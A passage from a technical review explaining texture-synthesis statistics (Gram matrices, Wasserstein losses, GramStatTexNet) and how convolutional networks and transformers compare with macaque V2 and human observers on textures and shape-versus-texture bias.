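Gram matrices do not separate a feature map's mean from its variance. The diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the sum of the map's squared activations, so it is 50 for a map with activations (5, 5) and also for one with activations (1, 7). Dividing by the number of positions gives the variance plus the square of the mean, which is 0 + 25 for the first map and 9 + 16 for the second. An image can therefore match another image's Gᵢᵢ with a lower mean and a higher variance.

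Vacher, Davila and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Interpolation for Probing Visual Perception*, removed this ambiguity by matching the means and the covariances of the feature maps separately. Their measure of mismatch is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. For a single feature map, their formula is

distance² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

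For the two maps above, this gives (5 − 4)² + (0 − 3)² = 10, even though their Gram matrices are identical.

They also offered a reason why means and covariances capture so much of a texture. The activations at one position form a point with N coordinates, one for each map, and a whole image gives a cloud of such points. For natural textures, the clouds were close to elliptical, meaning that, after correcting for the cloud's stretch, points become rarer at the same rate in every direction. The mean and covariance of such a cloud determine everything except how quickly points become rarer away from its center, and the synthesized images came to match the original's rate without being constrained to. Clouds from photographs of natural scenes were less elliptical, which may be why the method works for gravel but fails for a street.

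Vacher and colleagues then mixed pairs of textures. With a trained VGG-19, their method produced a uniform blend. The ordinary Gram loss produced patches of one texture next to patches of the other, and so did their method with untrained networks. Training therefore seems to affect mixtures of textures more than it affects the quality of each texture. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of examples, and the results of mixing can be inconsistent. A colour version of the Portilla–Simoncelli program gave uniform blends in this study, whereas Portilla and Simoncelli had got a patchwork from plaster and brick.

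Smooth blends give experimenters a graded series of images. Vacher and colleagues made a series from spectrally matched noise to natural texture and recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques. As the images became more like the texture, the information that a decoder could extract from V4 increased in proportion. It did not increase in V1, which agrees with earlier recordings made with Portilla–Simoncelli textures. When people viewed blends between textures, the apparent change kept pace with the mixture for some pairs but came mostly around a threshold for others.

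### Matching the whole distribution

Means and covariances still leave out part of a cloud's shape. Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues (2020), in *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis*, proposed a loss that reaches zero only when the clouds are identical. For each layer, the program:

1. combines the feature maps into one, using random weights
2. sorts the combined values from lowest to highest
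3. does the same for the synthetic image, with the same weights
4. averages the squared differences between the two sorted lists.

The synthesis draws new random weights at every step. For the maps (5, 5) and (1, 7), the average squared difference is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, and Vacher and colleagues' formula gives the same result.

Heeger and Bergen had matched ranks for each filter separately. Matching ranks for random combinations of filters also matches the relations between them. This is similar to Zhu and colleagues' theorem about the histograms of all linear filters, but applied inside each layer of the network.

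The new loss removed a common fault of Gram-based textures, in which contrast varies across the image for no reason. It took about 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computation as the Gram loss. Part of the improvement may come just from matching the means, since Heitz and colleagues compared their loss only with the Gram loss, not with a loss that matches means and covariances separately.

Even a perfect match of this kind ignores position. If a layer's activations form a checkerboard, shuffling the squares leaves the sorted lists unchanged. To address this, Heitz and colleagues let the user label regions of the image, such as the light and dark squares, so that the program compares only activations with the same label. Because such labels are not always available, *Long Range Constraints for Neural Texture Synthesis Using Sliced Wasserstein Loss* (Yin and Chua, 2022) proposes additional statistics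 for long-range structure.

Richer statistics make better pictures, but they have drawbacks for research on vision. They narrow the set of matched images, and each statistic is harder to interpret. When a neuron responds equally to a photograph and its match, a researcher can say little about which of the hundreds of thousands of constrained, unnamed products mattered.

### Correlations with names

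*GramStatTexNet* (DuTell, Yun and colleagues, 2026) returned to filters with known properties and kept the Gram matrix. The model uses a steerable pyramid with four orientations, six scales and three colour channels. As in the Portilla–Simoncelli model, each oriented filter has a line output, an edge output and a magnitude, which makes 216 oriented outputs. Another 24 unoriented outputs, for the finest detail and for blurred copies, bring the total to 240.

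Multiplying every output by itself and by every other output gives 28,920 statistics, and nine pixel statistics bring the total to 28,929. Each has a name, such as the correlation between vertical and horizontal magnitudes at one scale and in one colour. DuTell and colleagues sorted them into families, which the table combines into five groups.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Pixel statistics and products within the finest detail or within the blurred copies | 246 |
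| Mainly products of an unoriented and an oriented output | 5,247 |
| Products of oriented outputs that differ in at most one property | 1,512 |
| Products of the same type of output (line, edge or magnitude) that differ in two or more of scale, orientation and colour | 6,588 |
| Products of different types of output that also differ in scale, orientation or colour | 15,336 |

The new model has about thirty times fewer statistics than the model of Gatys and colleagues, which has 852,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage, because smaller versions of the earlier model had 177,000 or 10,000 statistics and lost little quality. The stronger argument for the new model is that its statistics are interpretable.

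DuTell and colleagues tested the new model on 141 photographs, three from each of 47 kinds of texture, using nine automatic measures of similarity. On every measure, it beat the colour version of the Portilla–Simoncelli model, which has about 8,400 statistics, for most of the 47 kinds. The model of Gatys and colleagues, which uses VGG-19, did better than the new model on the three measures based on deep networks, two of which use VGG features themselves. The new model did better on the other six. Some of those six, such as structural similarity, compare two images position by position, which is a questionable way to judge textures because their elements are meant to change position.

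No family of statistics was enough by itself, not even the largest, with 15,336 statistics. The removal tests are more informative. Removing the largest family caused little visible loss, so the others must largely make up for it. But removing the products of unoriented and oriented outputs, which relate a texture's oriented detail to its blurred background or its finest detail, visibly spoiled the textures.

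The 1,758 statistics in the first and third groups of the table resemble part of the Portilla–Simoncelli set. Used alone, they preserved only a rough likeness. A random selection of 1,000 from all 28,929 sometimes gave acceptable textures, so the small number of statistics does not fully explain the poor match. DuTell and colleagues argue that much of a texture's identity lies in correlations between filters that differ in several properties at once, most of which the classical models leave out.

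They also ranked the statistics by usefulness for recognising a texture. They trained a single layer to compress the 28,929 values to 100, so that pieces of the same photograph were close together and pieces of different photographs far apart. The 5,000 statistics with the greatest weight in this layer were enough for acceptable synthesis, and the lowest-ranked statistics gave very poor results. But random selections did better than top-ranked selections of the same size. A good synthetic texture has to match the original in many respects, including those that hardly differ between materials, and a random selection covers more of them.

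DuTell and colleagues suggest that V2 or later areas might encode the correlations across several properties. They have not tested this idea on neurons or the textures on human observers.

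## Matched textures shown to network layers, from 2018

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz repeated the V2 experiment with AlexNet in place of monkeys, using the textures and noise images from the 2013 recordings. They asked at which layer the network starts to respond more to texture than to spectrally matched noise, and whether this depends on training. They reported the work in the preprint *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) and more fully in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (2020).

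### Texture against noise in AlexNet

The researchers used a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. From the first layer, they kept the 48 filters that are selective for orientation and left out the other 48, which respond more to colour. From the second layer, they kept the 128 filters that receive their input from the orientation-selective ones. They read each filter at four positions in the centre of the image, which gave 192 units in layer 1 and 512 in layer 2. To imitate a recording session, they drew about a hundred units at random and averaged their modulation indices, repeating this 10,000 times.

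| | Layer 1, or V1 | Layer 2, or V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained AlexNet | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| Random weights in layer 2 only | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Macaque neurons | about 0 | about 0.12 |

In the trained network, 11% of layer-1 units and 94% of layer-2 units preferred texture. This increase resembles the one from V1 to V2 but is larger.

Rectification may explain why layer 1 responds slightly more to noise than to textures. Suppose a filter's output on noise is always 1 or −1, and its output on a texture is 0 at three quarters of positions and 2 or −2 at the rest. The average square is 1 in both cases, as matched spectra require. Rectification sets negative values to zero, after which the noise averages 0.5 and the texture 0.25. Filter outputs on natural textures tend to be sparse in this way, so a small negative index in layer 1 doesn't necessarily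 mean that the spectra were badly matched.

This measure depends heavily on training. When both layers had random weights, the difference between them was tiny, though still statistically detectable. When layer 1 was trained and layer 2 had random weights, some of the effect remained, probably because trained first-layer filters each cover a narrow range of orientations and spatial frequencies, giving layer 2 useful inputs to combine.

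This is compatible with the good textures that Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues synthesized from random filters. Synthesis needs only a set of products that together constrain the image tightly, and a random layer can supply them even if its units, on average, respond no more to texture than to noise.

The network was less like the cortex on other measures. The ratio of variance between families to variance between samples rose from 0.18 in layer 1 to 0.29 in layer 2, whereas in monkeys it rose from 0.4 in V1 to 0.63 in V2. The monkey analysis also had to separate out variability between repetitions, which a network doesn't have, so the absolute values are hard to compare. In a two-dimensional map of the responses, 103 V2 neurons were enough for samples from the same family to form clear groups. Laskar and colleagues found clear groups in layer 2 when they used 2,048 units, but not when they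 used 103.

### Choosing units that resemble V2

An average over families does not show which textures have the largest effect. When the researchers ranked the 15 families by modulation index, the ranking from a random set of layer-2 units only partly matched the ranking from V2 (rank correlation 0.65). They then asked whether a particular set of 103 units would match better.

They left out units that gave no response to some family, so 432 of the 512 remained. Their main method builds the set one unit at a time. If t is the list of V2's average indices for the 15 families and mⱼ is the same list for unit j, each step adds the unit that minimizes

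‖t − (1/k) Σ mⱼ‖²

where k is the number of units chosen so far, including the new one. The error they report is the distance between the two lists, which is the square root of the summed squared differences.

A close fit shows that the layer contains units whose average matches V2's average, but not that any single unit behaves like a V2 neuron. For example, with two families, V2's indices might be (0.3, 0.1) and three units might have indices (0.5, 0), (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3). The method first picks the third unit, which is closest to V2, then adds the first, for an error of 0.11. It misses the best pair, the first and second units, which average exactly (0.3, 0.1) even though neither resembles V2 by itself.

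| Units | Tested on | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, selected | New images from the same families | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Layer 2, random | No fitting | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Layer 2, selected | New images from the same families | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Layer 2, selected | A family left out of the selection | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Layer 1 does not match V2 at all. A layer with an index of 0 for every family would have an error of at least 0.46, because V2's average index is about 0.12. Two other fitting methods, including one that could weight each unit separately, did no better with layer 1.

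The last row is the most demanding test, and its result is much weaker than the third row's. When the researchers left a whole family out, the selected units predicted its index only slightly better than random units had, and they ranked the families less well (a rank correlation of 0.46, against 0.65). With 15 families, that difference in ranking could easily be chance. Still, most of the gain from selecting units evidently applies only to the families used to select them.

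Choosing 103 units from 432 leaves a lot of freedom to match 15 numbers. In the 2018 preprint, the selected units fitted the original images almost perfectly, with an error of 0.03. After the researchers made 15 times as many images, the error was 0.20 on the images used for selection and 0.22 on new ones.

The quality of the fit depended on training. With random weights in both layers, the error for layer 2 was 0.52, and stacking three or four random layers did not help. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter, which keeps their values but destroys their spatial arrangement, gave only a slightly better fit than random weights. The preprint also reports fits for HMAX and ScatNet, two older models whose filters are mostly designed by hand. Their second layers fitted V2 better than their first layers did, but not as well as AlexNet's second layer.

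### The step at which sensitivity appears

A layer of AlexNet performs several operations in turn, and Laskar and colleagues measured the response after each one. In layer 2, the error was 0.33 after rectification and 0.22 after pooling. It stayed at 0.22 after normalization, which divides each response by a measure of activity in neighbouring filters. A network retrained without normalization had an error of 0.30, so normalization helps but is not essential.

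The preprint attributed the main improvement to pooling and the published paper attributed it to rectification, although the errors hardly changed between the two versions. The published explanation fits the results better, because the error fell by about 0.3 between the output of layer 1 and the rectified output of layer 2, and by a further 0.11 with pooling.

Results from before rectification are harder to interpret because the modulation index does not work for negative responses. The index should never exceed 1, but if a unit's output is 3 for texture and −2 for noise, its index is 5/1, or 5. The high error before rectification may therefore be a fault of the measure.

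A better reason to expect rectification to matter is that it makes the average of a layer-2 output depend on whether layer-1 features occur together. Before rectification, each layer-2 output is a weighted sum of layer-1 outputs, so its average over a large texture is the same weighted sum of the layer-1 averages. That average can separate texture from noise only to the extent that layer 1 already does.

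### Higher layers and a second network

The researchers applied the same selection to all five convolutional layers of AlexNet and to the five pooling layers of VGG-16, a slightly smaller version of VGG-19.

| Layer | AlexNet, mean index | AlexNet, rank correlation with V2, random units | AlexNet, error after selection | VGG-16, error after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
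| 2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Layer 4 is the best match to V2 in both networks according to the last two columns. In the first two columns, only AlexNet's layer 2 resembles V2, and AlexNet's layer 3 responds more strongly on average to noise than to texture. The results differ because a layer can fit V2 well after selection as long as it contains units with a wide range of indices, which every layer except layer 1 does. The unselected averages are therefore better evidence for a correspondence between layer 2 and V2, and they support it only in AlexNet.

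In VGG-16, the largest improvement came between the second and third pooling layers. VGG's filters are small, so its receptive fields grow slowly. They are 16 pixels wide at the second pooling layer and 44 at the third, compared with 39 in AlexNet's layer 2. Sensitivity to texture seems to depend on how much of the image a unit covers as well as on the number of layers before it. VGG-16's third pooling layer comes after seven convolutions, so counting layers is a poor way to match a network to the cortex.

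### Choices that can create or hide an effect

In the original images, a typical V2 receptive field would span about 150 pixels. Laskar and colleagues shrank the images to a quarter of their width, which reduced this span to about 38 pixels. They also halved the step between filter positions in AlexNet's first layer. This reduced the receptive fields in layer 2 from 67 pixels to 39, so they covered about as much of each texture as the neurons' receptive fields did. Results without shrinking were similar but fitted the recordings slightly less well.

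Brain-Score uses another convention, in which the network's 224-pixel input represents 8 degrees of the visual field. The 4-degree textures then fill a circle 112 pixels across, and a V2 receptive field covers about 56 pixels, close to the 67 of an unmodified AlexNet. The two conventions therefore agree fairly well for this layer of this network, but they would not for every network. Researchers prefer the 8-degree setting because it gives the best predictions for most networks, as Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) explain in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, so the scale is another fitted parameter.

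When Laskar and colleagues shrank the images further to suit the small receptive fields in VGG-16's second layer, the fit became much worse, probably because the textures blurred. This is consistent with Lieber and colleagues' finding that most of the difference between texture and noise is in the fine detail. A layer that seems insensitive may have received images too coarse to contain the structure, or may have receptive fields too small to cover it.

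Small errors in the match matter more for networks than for neurons. A network gives the same response to an image every time, so even a tiny difference in contrast or spectrum produces a repeatable difference in its output. Resizing, cropping and rounding to 256 grey levels can change the matched statistics after synthesis, so an experimenter should measure the images that enter the network. Laskar and colleagues reset the mean and contrast of every image after shrinking it, which removes the two most obvious mismatches.

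A subtler problem is that AlexNet was trained on colour photographs of objects, which look nothing like spectrally matched noise. A unit could respond less to noise because it detects higher-order structure, or only because training gave the network few filters suited to noise. For a unit in the middle of a network, these explanations may be nearly equivalent. The distinction matters if the experimenter wants to generalize, because a network trained on noisier pictures might give a different result. Laskar and colleagues obtained a similar result after training on photographs of places instead of objects, but these are natural images too.

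### Training one stage at a time

Training a network to name objects shapes its early layers only indirectly, through errors made at the output. In *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) gave each of AlexNet's first two stages its own training objective and used no labels.

For every photograph, their program makes two distorted versions of a patch. Each stage should respond in the same way to both versions, and its outputs should not duplicate one another. If cᵢⱼ is the correlation across patches between output i for the first version and output j for the second, the stage minimizes

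Σᵢ (1 − cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cᵢⱼ²

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. The second stage gets patches twice as wide as the first (96 pixels instead of 48) and stronger distortions, because it has larger receptive fields and can perform a more complex task. Errors in the second stage do not alter the first.

The researchers then used weighted sums of each model's units to predict the responses of the 103 V2 neurons from 2013. Their model explained more of the variance than any other network they trained with the same architecture, and more than any on the Brain-Score leaderboard in June 2024. Networks on that leaderboard that named objects more accurately did not tend to predict V1 or V2 responses better. Training on photographs helps, but better recognition evidently does not make the early layers more like the cortex.

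A model of V1 that was hand-built rather than learned, and that filters the image and pools the results, explained nearly 30% of the variance in V2 responses. Parthasarathy and colleagues therefore looked separately at the quarter of V2 neurons that this model predicted worst, where it explained at most 4% of the variance. All the models did poorly on these neurons, but theirs was about 5 percentage points ahead of the strongest competitor, an AlexNet trained to resist small changes to its input that were designed to mislead it.

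The modulation index gave a clearer result. Its rank correlation with V2 across the 15 families was 0.90 for the new model, and 0.58 or less for both the AlexNet trained on objects and the one trained to resist misleading changes. These differences were only just significant (p = 0.040 and 0.047), and no model reproduced the full spread of indices across neurons. The object-trained network's agreement with V2 is close to what Laskar and colleagues found without selecting units.

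Two earlier methods also trained each stage separately but predicted V2 worse than ordinary training did, so separate training is not enough. One of them used nearly the same objective but trained both stages with the strong distortions designed for whole networks. The advantage seems to come from matching the task's difficulty to the stage.

The researchers also froze the two stages and trained the rest of AlexNet on top of them to name objects. On blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures, the network's pattern of right and wrong answers was closer to people's than after ordinary training. Its agreement with people was 0.211, compared with 0.165 for ordinary training and 0.43 between two people, where 0 is chance agreement. This suggests that the early stages affect decisions, but it does not show that their sensitivity to texture is responsible.

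### Textures and noise predicted separately

Yerxa and colleagues reported predictions for textures and noise separately, since an overall score can hide that a model predicts one much better than the other. Their model has three stages, each with its own training objective, and learns from artificial videos made by sliding and zooming across a photograph. Later stages average over larger regions and longer periods, so one stream of images can train all three. The researchers compared their model with others, including an AlexNet trained on objects, one trained to resist misleading changes, one with random weights, and two models made from steerable pyramids.

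The models predicted V2's responses to textures significantly better than its responses to noise, but there was no such difference in V1. Most of the models shared this pattern, so it probably reflects the recordings more than any particular kind of training.

The networks may score lower for noise than for textures because V2's responses to noise contain less systematic variation to predict. V2 neurons fire less for noise, and the noise images may also differ less from one another in their effect on V2. Either would make random variation a larger share of the total, which lowers the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The difference in scores therefore does not establish that the networks capture what V2 does with higher-order structure. A fair comparison would divide each score by the highest score that the neurons' own variability allows.

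Training made less difference here than in the study by Laskar and colleagues, particularly for V1, where an AlexNet trained on objects was only modestly better than one with random weights. This is largely because a weighted sum of thousands of random units can approximate many different responses, so a test that allows unlimited units understates what training contributes. Yerxa and colleagues therefore limited each prediction to between 5 and 1,000 units. In V1, the random network came close to the object-trained one only when it could use hundreds of units. In V2, the models differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict.

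In all three areas, the new model predicted responses better than the AlexNet trained on objects and about as well as the one trained to resist misleading changes. For V1, hand-built filters still predicted responses better than any trained network. When the researchers let errors pass between the stages, or trained the whole network from its final stage alone, the predictions worsened only modestly. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the objective or the training images, which included grey and noisy frames. Those frames are closer to the grey textures and noise shown to the monkeys than ordinary colour photographs are.

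### Agreement with human texture categories

A network could respond more strongly to texture than to noise and still group textures differently from people. De Paolis and colleagues tested for this difference in the twelve-network study mentioned earlier. They clustered the photographs by their Gram matrices at each of five layers in every network, then compared the clusters with the 47 human classes.

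For most networks the agreement grew with depth and was highest in the last of the five layers. The best result, about 2.7 of 5.5 bits, is equivalent only to narrowing 47 classes down to about seven. This is a lower limit on what the Gram matrices contain, because the clustering did not use the labels and gave every entry equal weight. A trained decoder could probably recover more. Some classes may also overlap, since they come from words such as "striped" and "woven", and a fabric can be both.

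Brain-Score's V2 score also had no positive correlation with the match to human classes (r = −0.26, p = 0.41). This score is the most relevant because Brain-Score computes it from responses to the 2013 textures and noise.

However, twelve networks are too few to rule out much. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.73 to 0.37 for the V2 correlation and about −0.65 to 0.48 for the average score. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would have less than a 40% chance of producing a significant result.

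The networks are also not independent, since five are ResNets of different depths, three are DenseNets and two are VGGs. The preprint's appendix lists very different Brain-Scores for some close relatives. ResNet-50 scores 0.395 for V4, while the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 score 0.062 and 0.012. Gaps this large may have more to do with how the benchmark handled those entries than with the networks, and two outliers can dominate a correlation among twelve points. The study is good evidence against a strong positive relationship, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

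### Transformers

Most current vision models are not convolutional. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and at every layer the representation of each patch can use information from all the others, however far apart. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared VGG-19 with three transformers: CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO-v2 and iGPT, which learned from images without labels.

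The researchers used the same 5,640 photographs and made three synthetic versions of each: a black-and-white pattern with matched 2-by-2 statistics, a Portilla–Simoncelli texture, and a texture matched on VGG-19's Gram matrices. For each photograph, they found its nearest neighbour in a layer's representation, then checked how near the synthetic versions of the two photographs were to each other. A score of 1 means nearest neighbours stay nearest, and 0 means the order is random.

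In CLIP, the scores among photographs, Portilla–Simoncelli textures and Gram-matched textures were at least 0.9, while the scores between the black-and-white patterns and those three were about 0.35. The other two transformers gave similar results, but VGG-19 scored only about 0.1 for every pair. When the researchers compared the networks with one another, the transformers agreed on every kind of texture. VGG-19 agreed with them strongly on photographs of objects, moderately on photographs of textures, and hardly at all on synthetic textures.

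VGG-19's low score is odd, because one set of textures was made to match its Gram matrices. The way the researchers summarized the responses may explain the score. They averaged each transformer's activations over positions in the image. If they did not do the same for VGG-19, the comparison favours the transformers, because synthesis moves the elements of a texture and would change a representation that depends on position. Averaging VGG-19's feature maps in the same way would show whether this explains the low score.

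The researchers also showed 51 people sets of three images for a fifth of a second and asked them to find the one of a different type. The more easily people told two types apart, the less the transformers' representations of those types agreed. VGG-19 showed no significant relationship. But four image types make only six pairs, and a correlation across six points must exceed 0.81 to be significant. The black-and-white patterns were easy to spot and the other types were harder to tell apart, so any model that separates those patterns from the rest would match people's results well.

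The two tasks also measure different things. A network could place all its synthetic images far from all the photographs, making them trivial to tell apart, and still keep the same neighbours within each set. The result is a reason to test more transformers with matched textures, but it can't show that attention between patches causes the difference, because the study included only one convolutional network and each transformer was trained on a different task from VGG-19.

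### Altered spectra, gratings and curves

Spectrally matched noise keeps an image's spectrum and removes everything else. Claman (2022), in *Comparing CNNs and the brain*, did the reverse and altered the spectra of images shown to AlexNet and VGG-16. Most layers responded most strongly when power fell with spatial frequency about as steeply as it does in natural scenes, though some early layers responded most strongly to images with more fine detail. As contrast rose, responses levelled off more for images with natural spectra, especially in late layers. These trends agree qualitatively with recordings from visual cortex.

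Claman also scrambled images by exchanging pixels at random. Early layers responded more strongly to the scrambled images and late layers to the intact ones. The early layers probably did so because scrambling turns smooth regions into fine, high-contrast detail, which drives small filters strongly. Scrambling changes both the spectrum and the higher-order statistics, so either change could explain the late layers' stronger response to intact images, an ambiguity that matched textures avoid.

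Gratings, the standard stimulus for V1, are less informative for a network's first layer because researchers can inspect its filters directly. They are more useful in later layers, where a unit's weights no longer show which stimuli it responds to most strongly.

Texture statistics largely leave out the curves of an object's outline. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes how researchers showed AlexNet simple silhouettes previously used to measure V4 neurons. Many units were selective for the curvature of a boundary at a particular place on the outline, and some kept this preference when the shape moved. A network that responds strongly to texture can therefore also carry information about shape, and images in which the two conflict are needed to tell which one determines how the network labels an object.

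## Images that set shape against texture, from 2018

A photograph of a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a correct label doesn't reveal which the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

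### How cue-conflict images are made

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which takes the Gram-matrix synthesis of Gatys and colleagues and adds a photograph of an object as a second target:

loss = a × (mismatch with the object's activations, position by position) + b × (mismatch with the texture's Gram matrices)

The activation term keeps the parts of the object in place, and the Gram term gives the whole image the texture's local statistics. The weights a and b set the balance between them.

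The images came from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle, car and clock. Their sources were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds (ten per category) and 48 photographs of textures (three per category). The texture for an animal was usually skin or fur, and for a bottle it was a photograph of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only photographs that all four of their networks labelled correctly, so that each network could recognise both the object and the texture before they were combined.

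These photographs allow 7,680 combinations. The researchers made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories are the same in 80 of these images and conflict in the other 1,200.

Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes onto the same 16 categories.

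### Shape bias in people and networks

If an observer names the shape's category S times and the texture's category T times, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

Hermann and colleagues reported that AlexNet named the shape for 16.4% of the images and the texture for 41.8%, which gives a shape bias of 16.4 / 58.2, or 28%. This calculation excludes the images for which AlexNet named neither, about 42% of the total.

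Geirhos and colleagues found a large gap between people and networks. The table below includes ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that later studies often use as the standard case.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized images | 81% |

AlexNet scored 42.9% here and 28% in the study by Hermann and colleagues, so shape bias is not a fixed property of an architecture.

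Two other groups of people saw the same images with different instructions. One group was told to name the shape and gave almost the same answers as the original group. The other was told to name the texture but still showed a substantial shape bias, so people apparently find it hard to ignore shape in these images.

For the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified mostly by shape. The researchers used different style transfer methods for the training and test images, so the network could not succeed by learning the quirks of one method.

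A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the correct class among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of the stylized images. The network trained on stylized images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which is less surprising given that the researchers started its training from a network already trained on ordinary photographs.

Training on stylized images also made the network more resistant to several distortions, such as added noise and low contrast, but less resistant to blur. Its average error on a standard set of 15 corruptions was no better than before (77.3 against 76.7). Training on both stylized and ordinary images reduced the error to 69.3.

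### How much small patches reveal

A network might prefer texture because ImageNet doesn't require anything else. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify ImageNet images without using overall shape. They modified ResNet-50 so that each unit in its last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square patch of the image. The resulting model, BagNet, computes the evidence for every class in each patch and averages it over the image. Its output therefore doesn't depend on where the patches are, and five separate wheels give it stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a whole bicycle does.

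BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of photographs when it used patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image's area. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%.

A small patch can contain a small shape, so this does not mean that texture alone is enough to recognise objects. BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, book jackets by their lettering, and the tench (a large fish) by the fingers of the people holding it in photos.

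It also doesn't show that ordinary networks work like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge gave VGG-16 texture-matched versions of photographs, in which the parts of the object were scrambled. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. But the synthesis matches VGG features, so some of that accuracy comes from how the images were made.

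A masking test avoids this problem. If a network only adds up local evidence, hiding several distant patches together should change its output by the sum of the changes from hiding each one alone. VGG-16's output changed by close to that sum when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated further from the sum, so adding up local evidence describes VGG-16 better than it describes ResNet-50.

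### What training changes

Hermann and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small letters, with either the large or the small letter as the correct answer. Both networks identified the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones, so the texture bias seems to come from ImageNet training.

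One cause was random cropping during training. Networks are usually trained on a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, enlarged to full size. Such a crop often contains an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped only the centre of each photograph, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%.

They then went back to random crops and changed the training step by step. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

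| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape named | Texture named | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

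The network gave the shape answer more than three times as often at the end as at the start, so the rise in shape bias was not due only to fewer texture answers. But its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Other changes had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, by matching distorted versions of the same picture, had a shape bias of 37.0%. One trained with labels and the same distortions reached 40.4%, so the distortions were probably more important than the training goal. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the visual cortex and had the highest Brain-Score at the time, had a shape bias of only 20.3%.

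### Shape information that the classifier does not use

Hermann and colleagues also trained linear decoders to classify either the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images from the activations of networks trained on ImageNet. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. At the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, decoding accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

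A network can encode shape and still classify by texture. Suppose a layer has one number for shape and one for texture, each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. In ordinary photographs the two agree, so a classifier that gives shape a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 3 is always right. For a cat with an elephant's skin, it computes 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs "elephant". A decoder trained to identify the shape in images whose shape and texture conflict would learn to give texture a weight of 0, and would output "cat" from the same two numbers.

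The texture bias may therefore come largely from how the network's final layers weight their inputs. In AlexNet, shape became harder to decode across the fully connected layers, which combine the last feature maps into class scores. In ResNet-50, it became harder to decode when the network averaged each feature map over all positions, before the classifier applied any weights. That averaging discards the positions of features, but it also cuts the decoder's input from 100,352 activations to 2,048, leaving it less information to use.

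Line drawings provide separate evidence, because they keep an object's contours and remove most of its texture. In *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) showed VGG-16 photographs and drawings of the same 42 objects. The network correctly classified 79% of the photographs but only 14% of the drawings, while people did about equally well on both. In its early and middle layers, objects that were similar to each other as photographs were also similar as drawings, but this was much less true in late layers.

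Singer and colleagues then retrained only the late layers, using about 51,000 drawings. The network now recognised drawings as well as it recognised photographs, although it still did poorly on rougher sketches. The earlier layers had evidently been supplying enough information about contours. However, the retraining changed three convolutional layers as well as the fully connected ones, so it doesn't show that the final classifier alone was the problem.

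### Removing one cue at a time

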